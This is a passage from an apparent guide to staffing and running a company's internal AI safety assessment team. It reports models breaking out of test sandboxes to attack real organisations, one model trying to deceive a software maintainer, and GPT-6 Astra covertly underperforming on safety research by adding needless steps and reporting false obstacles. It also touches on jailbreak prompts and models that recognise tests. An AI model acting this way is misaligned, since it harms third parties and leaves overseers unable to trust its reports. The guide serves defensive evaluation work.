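Early sign-off is another problem. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees did not have enough time to complete their tests properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. When the launch date is fixed and the tests run late, testers come under pressure to approve a model on partial results. Engineers may also ship a different version from the one the testers approved. An approval should name the exact version and list the unfinished tests, and it should lapse when the model changes.

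Access can also come too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so a gate just before public release would not have prevented the attack. Northgate needs a gate before its employees first use a model, and somebody should check the test environment before anyone runs a dangerous test in it.

Reorganisations can leave duties without an owner. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, having already closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). Staff may well continue the work elsewhere, but a company should name a new owner for each duty before it dissolves the old team. In California it may have to do so, because it must follow its published framework.

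The other danger is that testers become afraid to report what they find.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had pushed for companies to cooperate more on safety and had warned against new model designs that would make it harder to see how a model reasons.

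OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also says that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

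The Wall Street Journal, in an account carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secrets about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected source of a news story about one of the models. Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR, denies leaking anything. Security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted chat app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

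The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

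Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company has good reason to protect its designs, and an employee who talks to outside assessors every day could break a rule by accident. But the dismissals can silence other employees even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak, a party to the dispute, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. OpenAI's policy already let any employee report a suspected breach of its safety framework, so a reporting channel was evidently not enough to reassure them.

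Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, employees should share information unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures. Written rules are especially important because California's protections for employees cover reports to the authorities and inside the company, but do not seem to cover conversations with an outside assessor.

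### A one-page charter

Northgate could put all of this into a charter like the one below. The deadlines are illustrative.

**Charter of the Northgate assessment team**

1. The team assesses Northgate's models and products for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks of any size, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It may add risks. Only the board may remove one.
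2. The team completes an assessment before employees first use a model, before customers get it, and after any new tool, training or change of safeguards that could alter the last result.
3. The head of assessment reports to the chief executive and meets the board's safety committee every quarter without other managers present. Only the board may dismiss the head.
4. Product groups run routine tests that the team has approved, and send it all the results.
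5. The team may see any checkpoint, code, data, log or incident record that it needs. Anyone who refuses a request must give the reason in writing.
6. No model passes a gate until the head of assessment has signed a report naming the exact version, the completed tests and the unfinished ones. Any tester may attach a dissent, which nobody may edit.
7. The head of assessment may hold a release. Only the chief executive may lift the hold, in writing and with reasons. The release then waits three working days so that the board's committee can reverse the decision.
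8. Employees may discuss anything with an approved outside assessor except the subjects on a written list. They use channels that the company has named, and the legal department answers questions about the list within one working day.
9. Employees may take concerns to the anonymous channel, the board's committee or the authorities. Northgate will not punish anyone for a concern raised in good faith.
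10. Before Northgate dismisses a member of the team, a reviewer outside the member's chain of command examines the evidence, and the member receives written reasons.
11. If Northgate reorganises the team, the chief executive first names a new owner for each duty in this charter.

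## Staffing the internal team

Northgate's charter commits its team to testing for risks ranging from chemical weapons to emotional manipulation, and no one person has the expertise to cover them all. The work divides into about eight roles. A small company can combine some of them, borrow people from other departments, and pay contractors for the rest.

| Role | What the person produces | How to get one |
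|---|---|---|
| Assessment lead | The test plan, and the report that the lead signs at the release gate | Hire |
| Machine-learning engineer | Versions of the model ready for testing, with the tools and prompts that bring out its abilities | Hire |
| Security tester | Working attacks on the product, with the steps to repeat them | Hire |
| Biology or chemistry specialist | Questions, marking guides, and a judgement of whether an answer would really help somebody make a weapon | Contract, then hire |
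| Behavioural scientist | Realistic scenarios with ordinary, distressed or gullible users, and measures of manipulation | Borrow from user research, or contract |
| Statistician | Sample sizes, margins of error, and a statement of what a negative result rules out | Borrow from data science |
| Test-infrastructure engineer | A sealed test environment, complete logs, and the means to rerun any test | Contract, then hire |
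| Report writer | The internal report, the system card, and the filings that the law requires | Borrow from documentation, then hire |

The team needs a statistician, though the role probably looks the most dispensable, because testers can misread a run of failures. Suppose Heron fails all forty of its practice break-ins. A tester who is tired and close to a launch could easily write that Heron can't break into this network. That conclusion would be wrong, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time would still fail all forty independent attempts about one time in eighteen ($0.93^{40} \approx 0.055$).

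Microsoft's AI Red Team includes experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology alongside security engineers, its founder, Siva Kumar, says in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*. The team's members speak 17 languages between them, and some never finished college or have been in prison. Siva Kumar thinks the industry is better at handling security failures than psychological harms because it has had more practice with security failures. A company that recruits only security testers will therefore tend to find problems it already knows how to fix.

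Borrowed staff cost little, but they return to a manager who may be responsible for the launch date. Northgate can reasonably borrow a statistician to calculate margins of error, but it shouldn't borrow the person who decides whether a result is alarming.

### How many people the work takes

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, and a company should replace them with its own. Suppose Northgate makes four major releases a year, each needing 32 person-weeks of assessment, and twelve minor ones, such as a new tool or a changed filter, needing 4 each:

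$$4 \times 32 + 12 \times 4 = 176 \text{ person-weeks}$$

Each team member has 24 weeks a year for assessments. The other 28 go to leave and holidays (6), training and recruitment (4), building and repairing tests (12), and incidents and questions from regulators (6). Northgate therefore needs $176/24 \approx 7.3$ people, or eight in practice.

The table splits those weeks by role and suggests how to fill teams of three sizes.

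| Role | Weeks per major release | Weeks per minor release | People needed | Team of 3 | Team of 10 | Team of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment lead | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-learning engineer | 8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Security tester | 7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Biology or chemistry specialist | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | Contract | 1 | 4 |
| Behavioural scientist | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | Contract | 1 | 3 |
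| Statistician | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | Borrow | 1 | 2 |
| Test-infrastructure engineer | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Contract | 1 | 3 |
| Report writer | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Borrow | 1 | 2 |

Northgate should hire the lead first, because the lead chooses everyone else. The next two hires should be a machine-learning engineer and a security tester. These three can supply 72 person-weeks a year, enough for two major releases and two minor ones. If Northgate keeps to its full schedule with only these three, it will have to get the other 104 person-weeks from contractors and borrowed staff, or skip tests.

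The fourth hire should be the infrastructure engineer, because a badly sealed test environment can itself cause harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The biology or chemistry specialist comes next, because mistakes in that subject have the worst consequences, followed by a report writer, because the legal deadlines are fixed. After that, Northgate can add a second engineer and a second security tester, and finally bring the statistician and the behavioural scientist in-house. With thirty people, the team can have separate specialists for biology and chemistry, and deputies who lead assessments in parallel.

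If Northgate doubles its release rate, the work rises to 352 person-weeks and requires 14.7 people. At four times the current rate, it requires 29.3 people, so a team of thirty makes sense at roughly that point. Product managers can double the number of releases within a quarter, but recruiting seven qualified testers takes much longer, so the head of assessment should see the release schedule before anyone commits to it.

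The average also understates the staff needed in busy months. Eight people working on nothing else can finish a major assessment in four weeks. If two major launches fall in the same month, Northgate needs sixteen people. With only eight, it must delay one launch or give each model half an assessment.

Each assessment is also likely to take more work over time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. As models manage longer tasks, testers have to build longer tasks and read longer records of what the model did. If a major release took 48 person-weeks instead of 32, Northgate would need ten people to keep the same schedule.

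### Headcount, pay and budgets

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced models. Estimates from the same month put METR at 21 to 50 people, Apollo Research at 15 to 20, and Britain's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff. In April, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person non-profit. METR has hired since then, so it probably has more staff now.

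METR's output gives some idea of what a team of about that size can do. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), between March and June 2026 METR published a risk assessment covering internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, reviewed several companies' own risk assessments, and released its testing platform for others to use. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity makes it measure some models late and skip others. A company can't skip its own models, so it has reason to plan for some spare capacity.

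The big developers seldom publish comparable numbers for their internal teams. Brundage and colleagues say only that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the developers' staff, specialised tools and computing budget. Computing is expensive enough that METR accepts free computing credits from AI companies, though it takes no money from them. Northgate should give its testers their own computing budget. Otherwise they will compete for machines with the people training the next model, who will usually get them.

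Reliable pay figures are even scarcer. Brundage and colleagues consider salaries above government levels critical for any body that oversees such a lucrative industry. Companies face the same pressure internally. If Northgate pays its testers less than the engineers who build Heron, the good testers will ask for a transfer. The simplest remedy is to match the engineers' pay bands.

To turn the staffing sum into a budget, suppose a tester costs $400,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads (an invented figure). Eight testers cost $3.2 million a year, and the 32 person-weeks for a major release cost about $533,000, because each tester has only 24 weeks a year for assessments. Computing and contractors are extra. The cost per release is useful in a budget meeting because an executive who wants an extra major launch can see its price.

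### Where the people come from

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role. Otherwise, he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, some development roles "can't be audited". That seems too strong for product testing, since Microsoft's testers found the outdated video tool described earlier by attacking the product, without a video engineer. His view is more convincing for choices that leave few traces in a finished product, such as how engineers filtered the training data. Northgate could list its development roles and mark the ones nobody on the assessment team understands. A team of three won't understand most of the roles, and the lead can use the list to decide whom to borrow.

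The team needs people who could build AI models but would rather test them, and there aren't many. METR's recent hiring suggests some places to look. It recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors, and hired an experienced chief operating officer. Trying out a contractor before offering a job suits a company that can't yet judge candidates well. The pool of conventional security testers is much larger. Brundage and colleagues describe penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a client's systems, as mature and widely practised, and testing for weaknesses specific to AI as far less developed.

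Companies and outside assessors also recruit from each other. This is faster than training newcomers, but only training increases the total number of testers. A tester who moves from METR to Northgate brings skills that Northgate would struggle to teach, but METR loses one of its 30 staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, to limit conflicts of interest. These periods, like the 12-month rule in California's AB 1405, temporarily reduce the already scarce supply of testers.

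Some tests also need people with security clearances. To judge whether Heron's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, a tester may have to compare it with classified facts. In the United States, a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a person for a clearance. A company of Northgate's size should probably leave these tests to government assessors. It may still want one employee with a clearance, so that officials can explain a bad result to someone at Northgate and help its engineers fix the problem. Unclassified material needs care too. Brundage and colleagues point out that biosecurity test questions and answer keys may themselves be unsafe to publish, so the team should limit who can read them.

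### Training security testers for AI work

Experienced security testers have to unlearn some of their old methods and assumptions about attackers. Siva Kumar's team had spent years attacking AI, but when it got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, it found that its tools, list of known failures and procedures no longer worked. The team also had to consider bored children and malicious adults with few technical skills, as well as professional hackers, because anyone who can type can attack a chatbot.

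Security testers also have to learn which attacks matter in practice. Researchers have written programs that generate strings of odd characters which, when added to a request, stop a model from refusing it. When Siva Kumar's team searched forums where people trade such tricks, it found none of these strings but plenty of hand-written prompts, such as the popular "Do Anything Now". Testers who enjoy sophisticated attacks may need persuading to start with these simpler prompts.

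Northgate could retrain a penetration tester in about a month, which is the time the staffing sum allows for training and recruitment:

1. In the first week, the tester sends Heron the same attack fifty times and counts the successes. Ordinary software usually responds to an attack the same way each time, whereas a language model may refuse on Monday and comply on Tuesday, so the tester has to learn to report a rate.
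2. The second week is for hand-written attacks, including those in circulation on public forums, in every language the tester speaks.
3. In the third week the tester combines them with familiar security flaws, for example by talking Heron into deleting a table from a customer's database.
4. In the last week the tester plays people who aren't hackers, such as a careless clerk or a grieving customer, with the behavioural scientist watching.

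As a final exam, the team can give a newcomer an old version of Heron whose flaws it has already documented and see how many the newcomer finds. The exam also checks the team's earlier work, because newcomers sometimes find flaws the team hadn't documented.

### AI models as assessment staff

AI models could ease the shortage of qualified people by doing some of the work. Microsoft's PyRIT already automates part of it, and newer models can do much more. METR found in the first half of 2026 that AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

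This suggests a division of labour between AI models and people. A model can build a practice network, run ten thousand attacks and sort the logs, because a person can check fairly quickly whether the network works and whether the logs match the scores. People would still decide which attacks a real criminal would bother with, because that requires the abilities that METR found weakest in models.

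METR tested something close to this in November 2026, when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can clear METR's bar and still not be useful to its researchers. Those researchers are demanding judges who already have good tests, and a company with none might find a mediocre design helpful. The models also improved enough in one year that Northgate should repeat the exercise itself every few months.

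Staff at Anthropic report much bigger gains in their own work. During an 11-week investigation, METR collected informal polls and interviews in which users of the company's best internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These are self-reports, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them otherwise. But suppose the figure is right, and that it applies to half of Northgate's assessment work. If $p$ is the share of the work that AI speeds up and $s$ is the speed-up, the team needs

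$$\frac{176}{24}\left((1-p)+\frac{p}{s}\right) = 7.3 \times \left(0.5 + \frac{0.5}{12}\right) \approx 4.0 \text{ people}$$

An infinitely fast AI would bring this down only to 3.7, because people still have to do the other half. Staff also have to check the AI's work. If that takes a third of the hours they used to spend on the automated half, Northgate needs 5.2 people.

Developers benefit from the same tools. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Faster progress needn't mean more releases, but if Northgate's release rate doubled, even the optimistic estimate would return to 7.9 people. AI help might only let the team keep up.

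#### When the AI assistant holds back

An AI model that does poor work specifically on safety tasks, without disclosing it, is a worse problem than one that does mediocre work. OpenAI reported such a case on 4 November 2026. Since August, its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model at the time, added needless preliminary steps to safety work, dropped solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, to test whether models commit sabotage, made no progress for days until the staff switched to another model.

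OpenAI then ran a controlled test, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes. Researchers prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. The researchers graded the work against a checklist that Astra couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items on the safety versions and about 16% on the capability versions. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

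The researchers then removed the runs that might explain the difference:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs in which that reasoning showed any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Most of the gap is therefore in runs where Astra had a passing doubt and never wrote down a decision to do less. This is only an association, because Astra may express more doubt about tasks it would do badly anyway, and removing those runs would shrink the gap even if the doubts caused nothing. The gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which fits the idea of excessive caution better.

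OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, finds the result unsurprising. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes his view that safety tasks resemble the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for an open refusal. An assessment team routinely assigns tasks like these, such as writing working exploits, finding ways around a monitor, and trying to make another model misbehave.

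Northgate cares less about the motive than about the effect on its reports. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra filtered out some test cases in a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. A tester who didn't notice would report a result for tests that never ran. If Astra quietly did a poor job of attacking Heron, Heron would look safer than it is. Because Astra works harder for the developers than for the testers, the testers would fall behind without knowing it.

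Supervisors can't count on catching this by reading the model's reasoning. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the sessions that had annoyed its researchers. The problem persists in newer models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

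Northgate can still use AI models for much of the labour if it checks their work as it would check that of a contractor with an unknown record. It can plant known flaws in a copy of Heron and count how many the AI tester finds. It can also give the same job to models from two companies and have a person investigate where their results differ. A program outside the AI's control should count the tests that ran, and a person should read a random sample of the logs, including those that look routine.

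Northgate can also copy OpenAI's paired tasks, although the comparison takes more data than a busy team might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the statistician would ask for about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.16 \times 0.84 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.16-0.10)^2} \approx 490$$

graded items under each framing. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number is higher. A team that tried twenty pairs, with one graded item each, and saw no difference would have learned very little about its assistant.

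## Running an assessment from test plan to release decision

Northgate now has a charter and a team, and Heron is almost ready to sell. The company still worries that the model could help a criminal break into a corporate network. The team has to investigate this risk and write a report that the head of assessment can sign at the release gate.

Safety frameworks typically split this work into two stages, which the Frontier Model Forum calls capability assessment and mitigation assessment. Testers first measure what the model can do. If its capabilities cross a danger threshold, they also measure how well the added safeguards work. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

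This order saves testers from spending weeks attacking the filters of a model that can't break into anything. But if they wrongly conclude that Heron is harmless, they never run the mitigation stage. Northgate should probably run both stages whenever Heron comes close to the threshold.

### Planning the tests

The assessment lead starts by writing down the harm and who would cause it, such as "Someone with no hacking experience uses an ordinary Heron account to get into a small firm's network and copy its customer records." A statement like "Heron is a cybersecurity risk" is too vague to test.

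*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual next step, which is to design proxy tasks because testers can't let a model attack a real firm. In this case, the tasks are break-ins on practice networks. Northgate then assumes that these networks are about as well defended as a real small firm's. The lead should state this assumption in the plan so that a colleague can challenge it.

An expert should also see the plan. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants from anyone who submits a test to its collection. It recommends asking an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier. If Northgate's security tester would use a scanner and Heron doesn't get one, the team will underestimate what Heron can do.

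A team of eight can't run every test it thinks of. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, suggests first working out what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If Northgate would add the same filter whatever the result, it can skip the test.

#### Fixed tasks or adaptive attacks

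A fixed set of practice break-ins takes little work to repeat, and Northgate can use it to compare Heron with the previous version. But the set can become too easy to show differences between good models, or its answers can leak into the training data. It may also measure the wrong skill, so the Frontier Model Forum advises checking whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, test real offensive ability or just puzzle-solving.

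In an adaptive test, an expert changes approach depending on what the model does. This is closer to how a criminal behaves, but two experts will get different results, and neither can repeat the test exactly. Northgate could use fixed tasks to measure capability and adaptive attacks to test the safeguards, since people who want to get past a filter will keep changing their approach.

#### Automated or human scoring

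Programs can score thousands of answers overnight. However, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from July 2026, warns that testers who rely on automated scoring tend to measure whatever a program can score. Its publisher, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network recommends that testers compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

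Black and colleagues require fully automated scoring, but discourage testers from asking an AI model to give marks out of ten. They would let a model check only whether an answer matches a known correct one. Northgate can score a practice break-in this way, because Heron either copied the file or didn't, but it needs people to judge whether a page of advice would help a novice.

#### Pass criteria

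The lead fixes the pass criteria before anyone tests the model, which is part of what researchers call preregistration. The International Network recommends that testers write and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they get access to the model.

Northgate's criteria (the numbers are illustrative) might be:

- Heron crosses the danger threshold if it completes at least 5 of 50 practice break-ins with its safeguards off.
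- The safeguards pass if testers can show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get help with a break-in succeed.

Without written criteria, a team that sees five successes two weeks before launch can easily persuade itself that the fifth doesn't count. But rigid criteria can keep testers from pursuing a danger that nobody planned for. Testers should be free to add tests, as long as they still report the results of the original ones.

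### Sealing the test environment

Heron will spend days trying to break into systems, so the infrastructure engineer has to make sure it can reach only the practice networks. Several organisations failed to do this in 2026.

OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face in July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models didn't have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the test environments, had left the machines connected to the internet. The instructions told the model that they weren't connected. In four of the runs, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as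 the fictional target. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic (2026).

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) lists a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini also entered real companies' systems during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

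AISI also had an incident, though it had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access, as a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

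#### What the managers got wrong

Anthropic had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening security across the company, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most tests, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

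AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the tests. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged them on 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within an hour, so live monitoring could have let them act about three days earlier.

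Faulty tasks added to the rule-breaking. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to break the rules, though AISI notes that in some runs the model did so even when it had everything it needed.

#### Checks before the first run

Anthropic now expects partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Northgate could turn them into a checklist:

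1. Cut off internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
3. Confirm that the model can solve the task within the rules.
4. List the systems and actions that are in and out of scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
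5. Run a live monitor that knows the scope, alerts a person and ends the run when the model goes outside it.

Instructions to the model are only one of the safeguards a test needs. When AISI later replayed its incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 sometimes went ahead with the attack even when researchers had added an explicit order not to. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

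Sealing the environment makes the test less realistic, since a real criminal can look things up and download tools. Northgate can recover some realism by putting copies of useful websites and tools inside the environment. Black and colleagues suggest static copies because live websites change, which makes scores drift. If a test needs a live connection, somebody should have to justify it. AISI has adopted that rule and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

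OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got limited internet access in September. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed training in October without internet access. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

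For the capability stage, Northgate tests Heron without its filters or refusal training. A test with the safeguards on would show what an ordinary customer can get, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The International Network wants testers to record which version they used and why.

The machine-learning engineer then tries to get the best performance out of Heron by rewording the instructions, adding tools, and letting the model reason for longer before it acts. This process is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The opposite mistake is to keep adjusting the instructions until they suit one set of tasks, which produces a score that the model won't match on new tasks.

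To avoid this, the International Network recommends three separate sets of tasks. If Northgate has 200 practice break-ins, it might divide them like this:

| Set | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 4 | Trying things by hand and watching what Heron does |
| Tuning | 146 | Comparing instructions, tools and settings |
| Final | 50 | One scored evaluation, after all the tuning |

Nobody looks at the final tasks during tuning. The network calls mixing the sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

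Fifty final tasks give only a rough estimate of Heron's true success rate. If Heron completes exactly five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. A team that expects a result near the threshold should build more tasks.

The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent ones ($1-0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$). The lead should use the ten-attempt rate if the criminal in the test plan could retry easily and unnoticed, and the single-attempt rate if the first failure would set off an alarm.

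### Testing the safeguards

Suppose Heron completes 9 of the 50 final tasks. It has crossed the threshold, so Northgate restores the safeguards and tries to get past them.

AISI tests models using both people, who are better at thinking of new approaches, and programs, which can try thousands of variations on them more easily. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually complied.

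The institute's red team also took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time. Northgate should record the time as well as the result, because a safeguard that takes an expert six hours to break will probably stop a casual attacker but not a determined criminal.

#### What 300 failures can prove

Northgate's testers make 300 attempts to get help with a break-in, and none succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence, the statistician sets this chance to 5%:

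$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. If people made a million similar attempts after release, 10,000 of them could succeed. After $n$ failures and no successes, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$. To meet its own criterion of fewer than 1 in 1,000, Northgate needs almost 3,000 attempts without a success, and the statistician should have pointed this out when the lead wrote the criterion.

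Serious failures can be rare. Anthropic's incidents involved six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 300 runs would have about a 99% chance of containing no bad runs.

Even the 1% limit applies only to attempts like Northgate's. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that testers can use capability tests to make statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how far the results carry over to a different context.

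The 10,000 successes in a million are not a worst case, because real attackers don't pick their attempts at random from Northgate's set. If one phrasing in a hundred gets past Heron's filter, a tester who picks phrasings at random succeeds 1% of the time. A criminal keeps trying until one works, which takes fewer than 100 attempts about 63% of the time, and then reuses it. If he posts it on a forum, everyone who reads the post can succeed on the first attempt.

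The 300 attempts may not be independent, either. If the testers used ten phrasings thirty times each, and every repeat of a phrasing gave the same result, they made only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is about 26%.

Runs can also affect each other in ways testers don't expect. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Testers should clear away everything a run has left behind before starting the next one.

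### Reading the logs

Next, someone has to check that the scores measure what they appear to measure. A model can score too high by cheating, for example by finding a solution file a tester left in the environment or deleting a check it was failing. It can score too low because a tool crashed, because the scoring program accepted answers only in a particular format, or because the model refused part of the task without saying so.

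The testers may also have the wrong version of the model. Engineers sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, or change a setting so that it can take in less text, and either can lower its abilities without anyone noticing. The International Network recommends a small trial run first to see whether the scores roughly match those the developer has reported. At Northgate, the training team should have its own scores for comparison.

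The International Network's document and Black and colleagues' standard together make a good checklist for the capability stage:

| Check | Mistake it catches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each test aims at one clearly defined ability | A low score that has nothing to do with hacking | Both |
| A person or a model has completed at least one task of each kind | An impossible task that looks like a lack of ability | Black and colleagues |
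| Nobody tuned the instructions on the final tasks | An inflated score | International Network |
| Testers ran each task several times and reported the uncertainty | A lucky or unlucky result | International Network |
| The records name the model version, settings and code | A result that nobody can repeat | International Network |
| A person has compared a sample of automated scores with their own | A faulty scoring program | International Network |
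| A person has read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs | Crashes, refusals and cheating | Both |

Neither document offers much help with the mitigation stage, so Northgate will have to adapt the checks itself. The International Network's document covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out red teaming and tests of a model's tendencies. Black and colleagues wrote theirs for tests of autonomous abilities.

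### When the model recognises the test

Checking the logs won't fully solve the problem of models that notice they are in a test and change their behaviour. AISI ran into this problem while investigating its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation without real internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add more and more evidence that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

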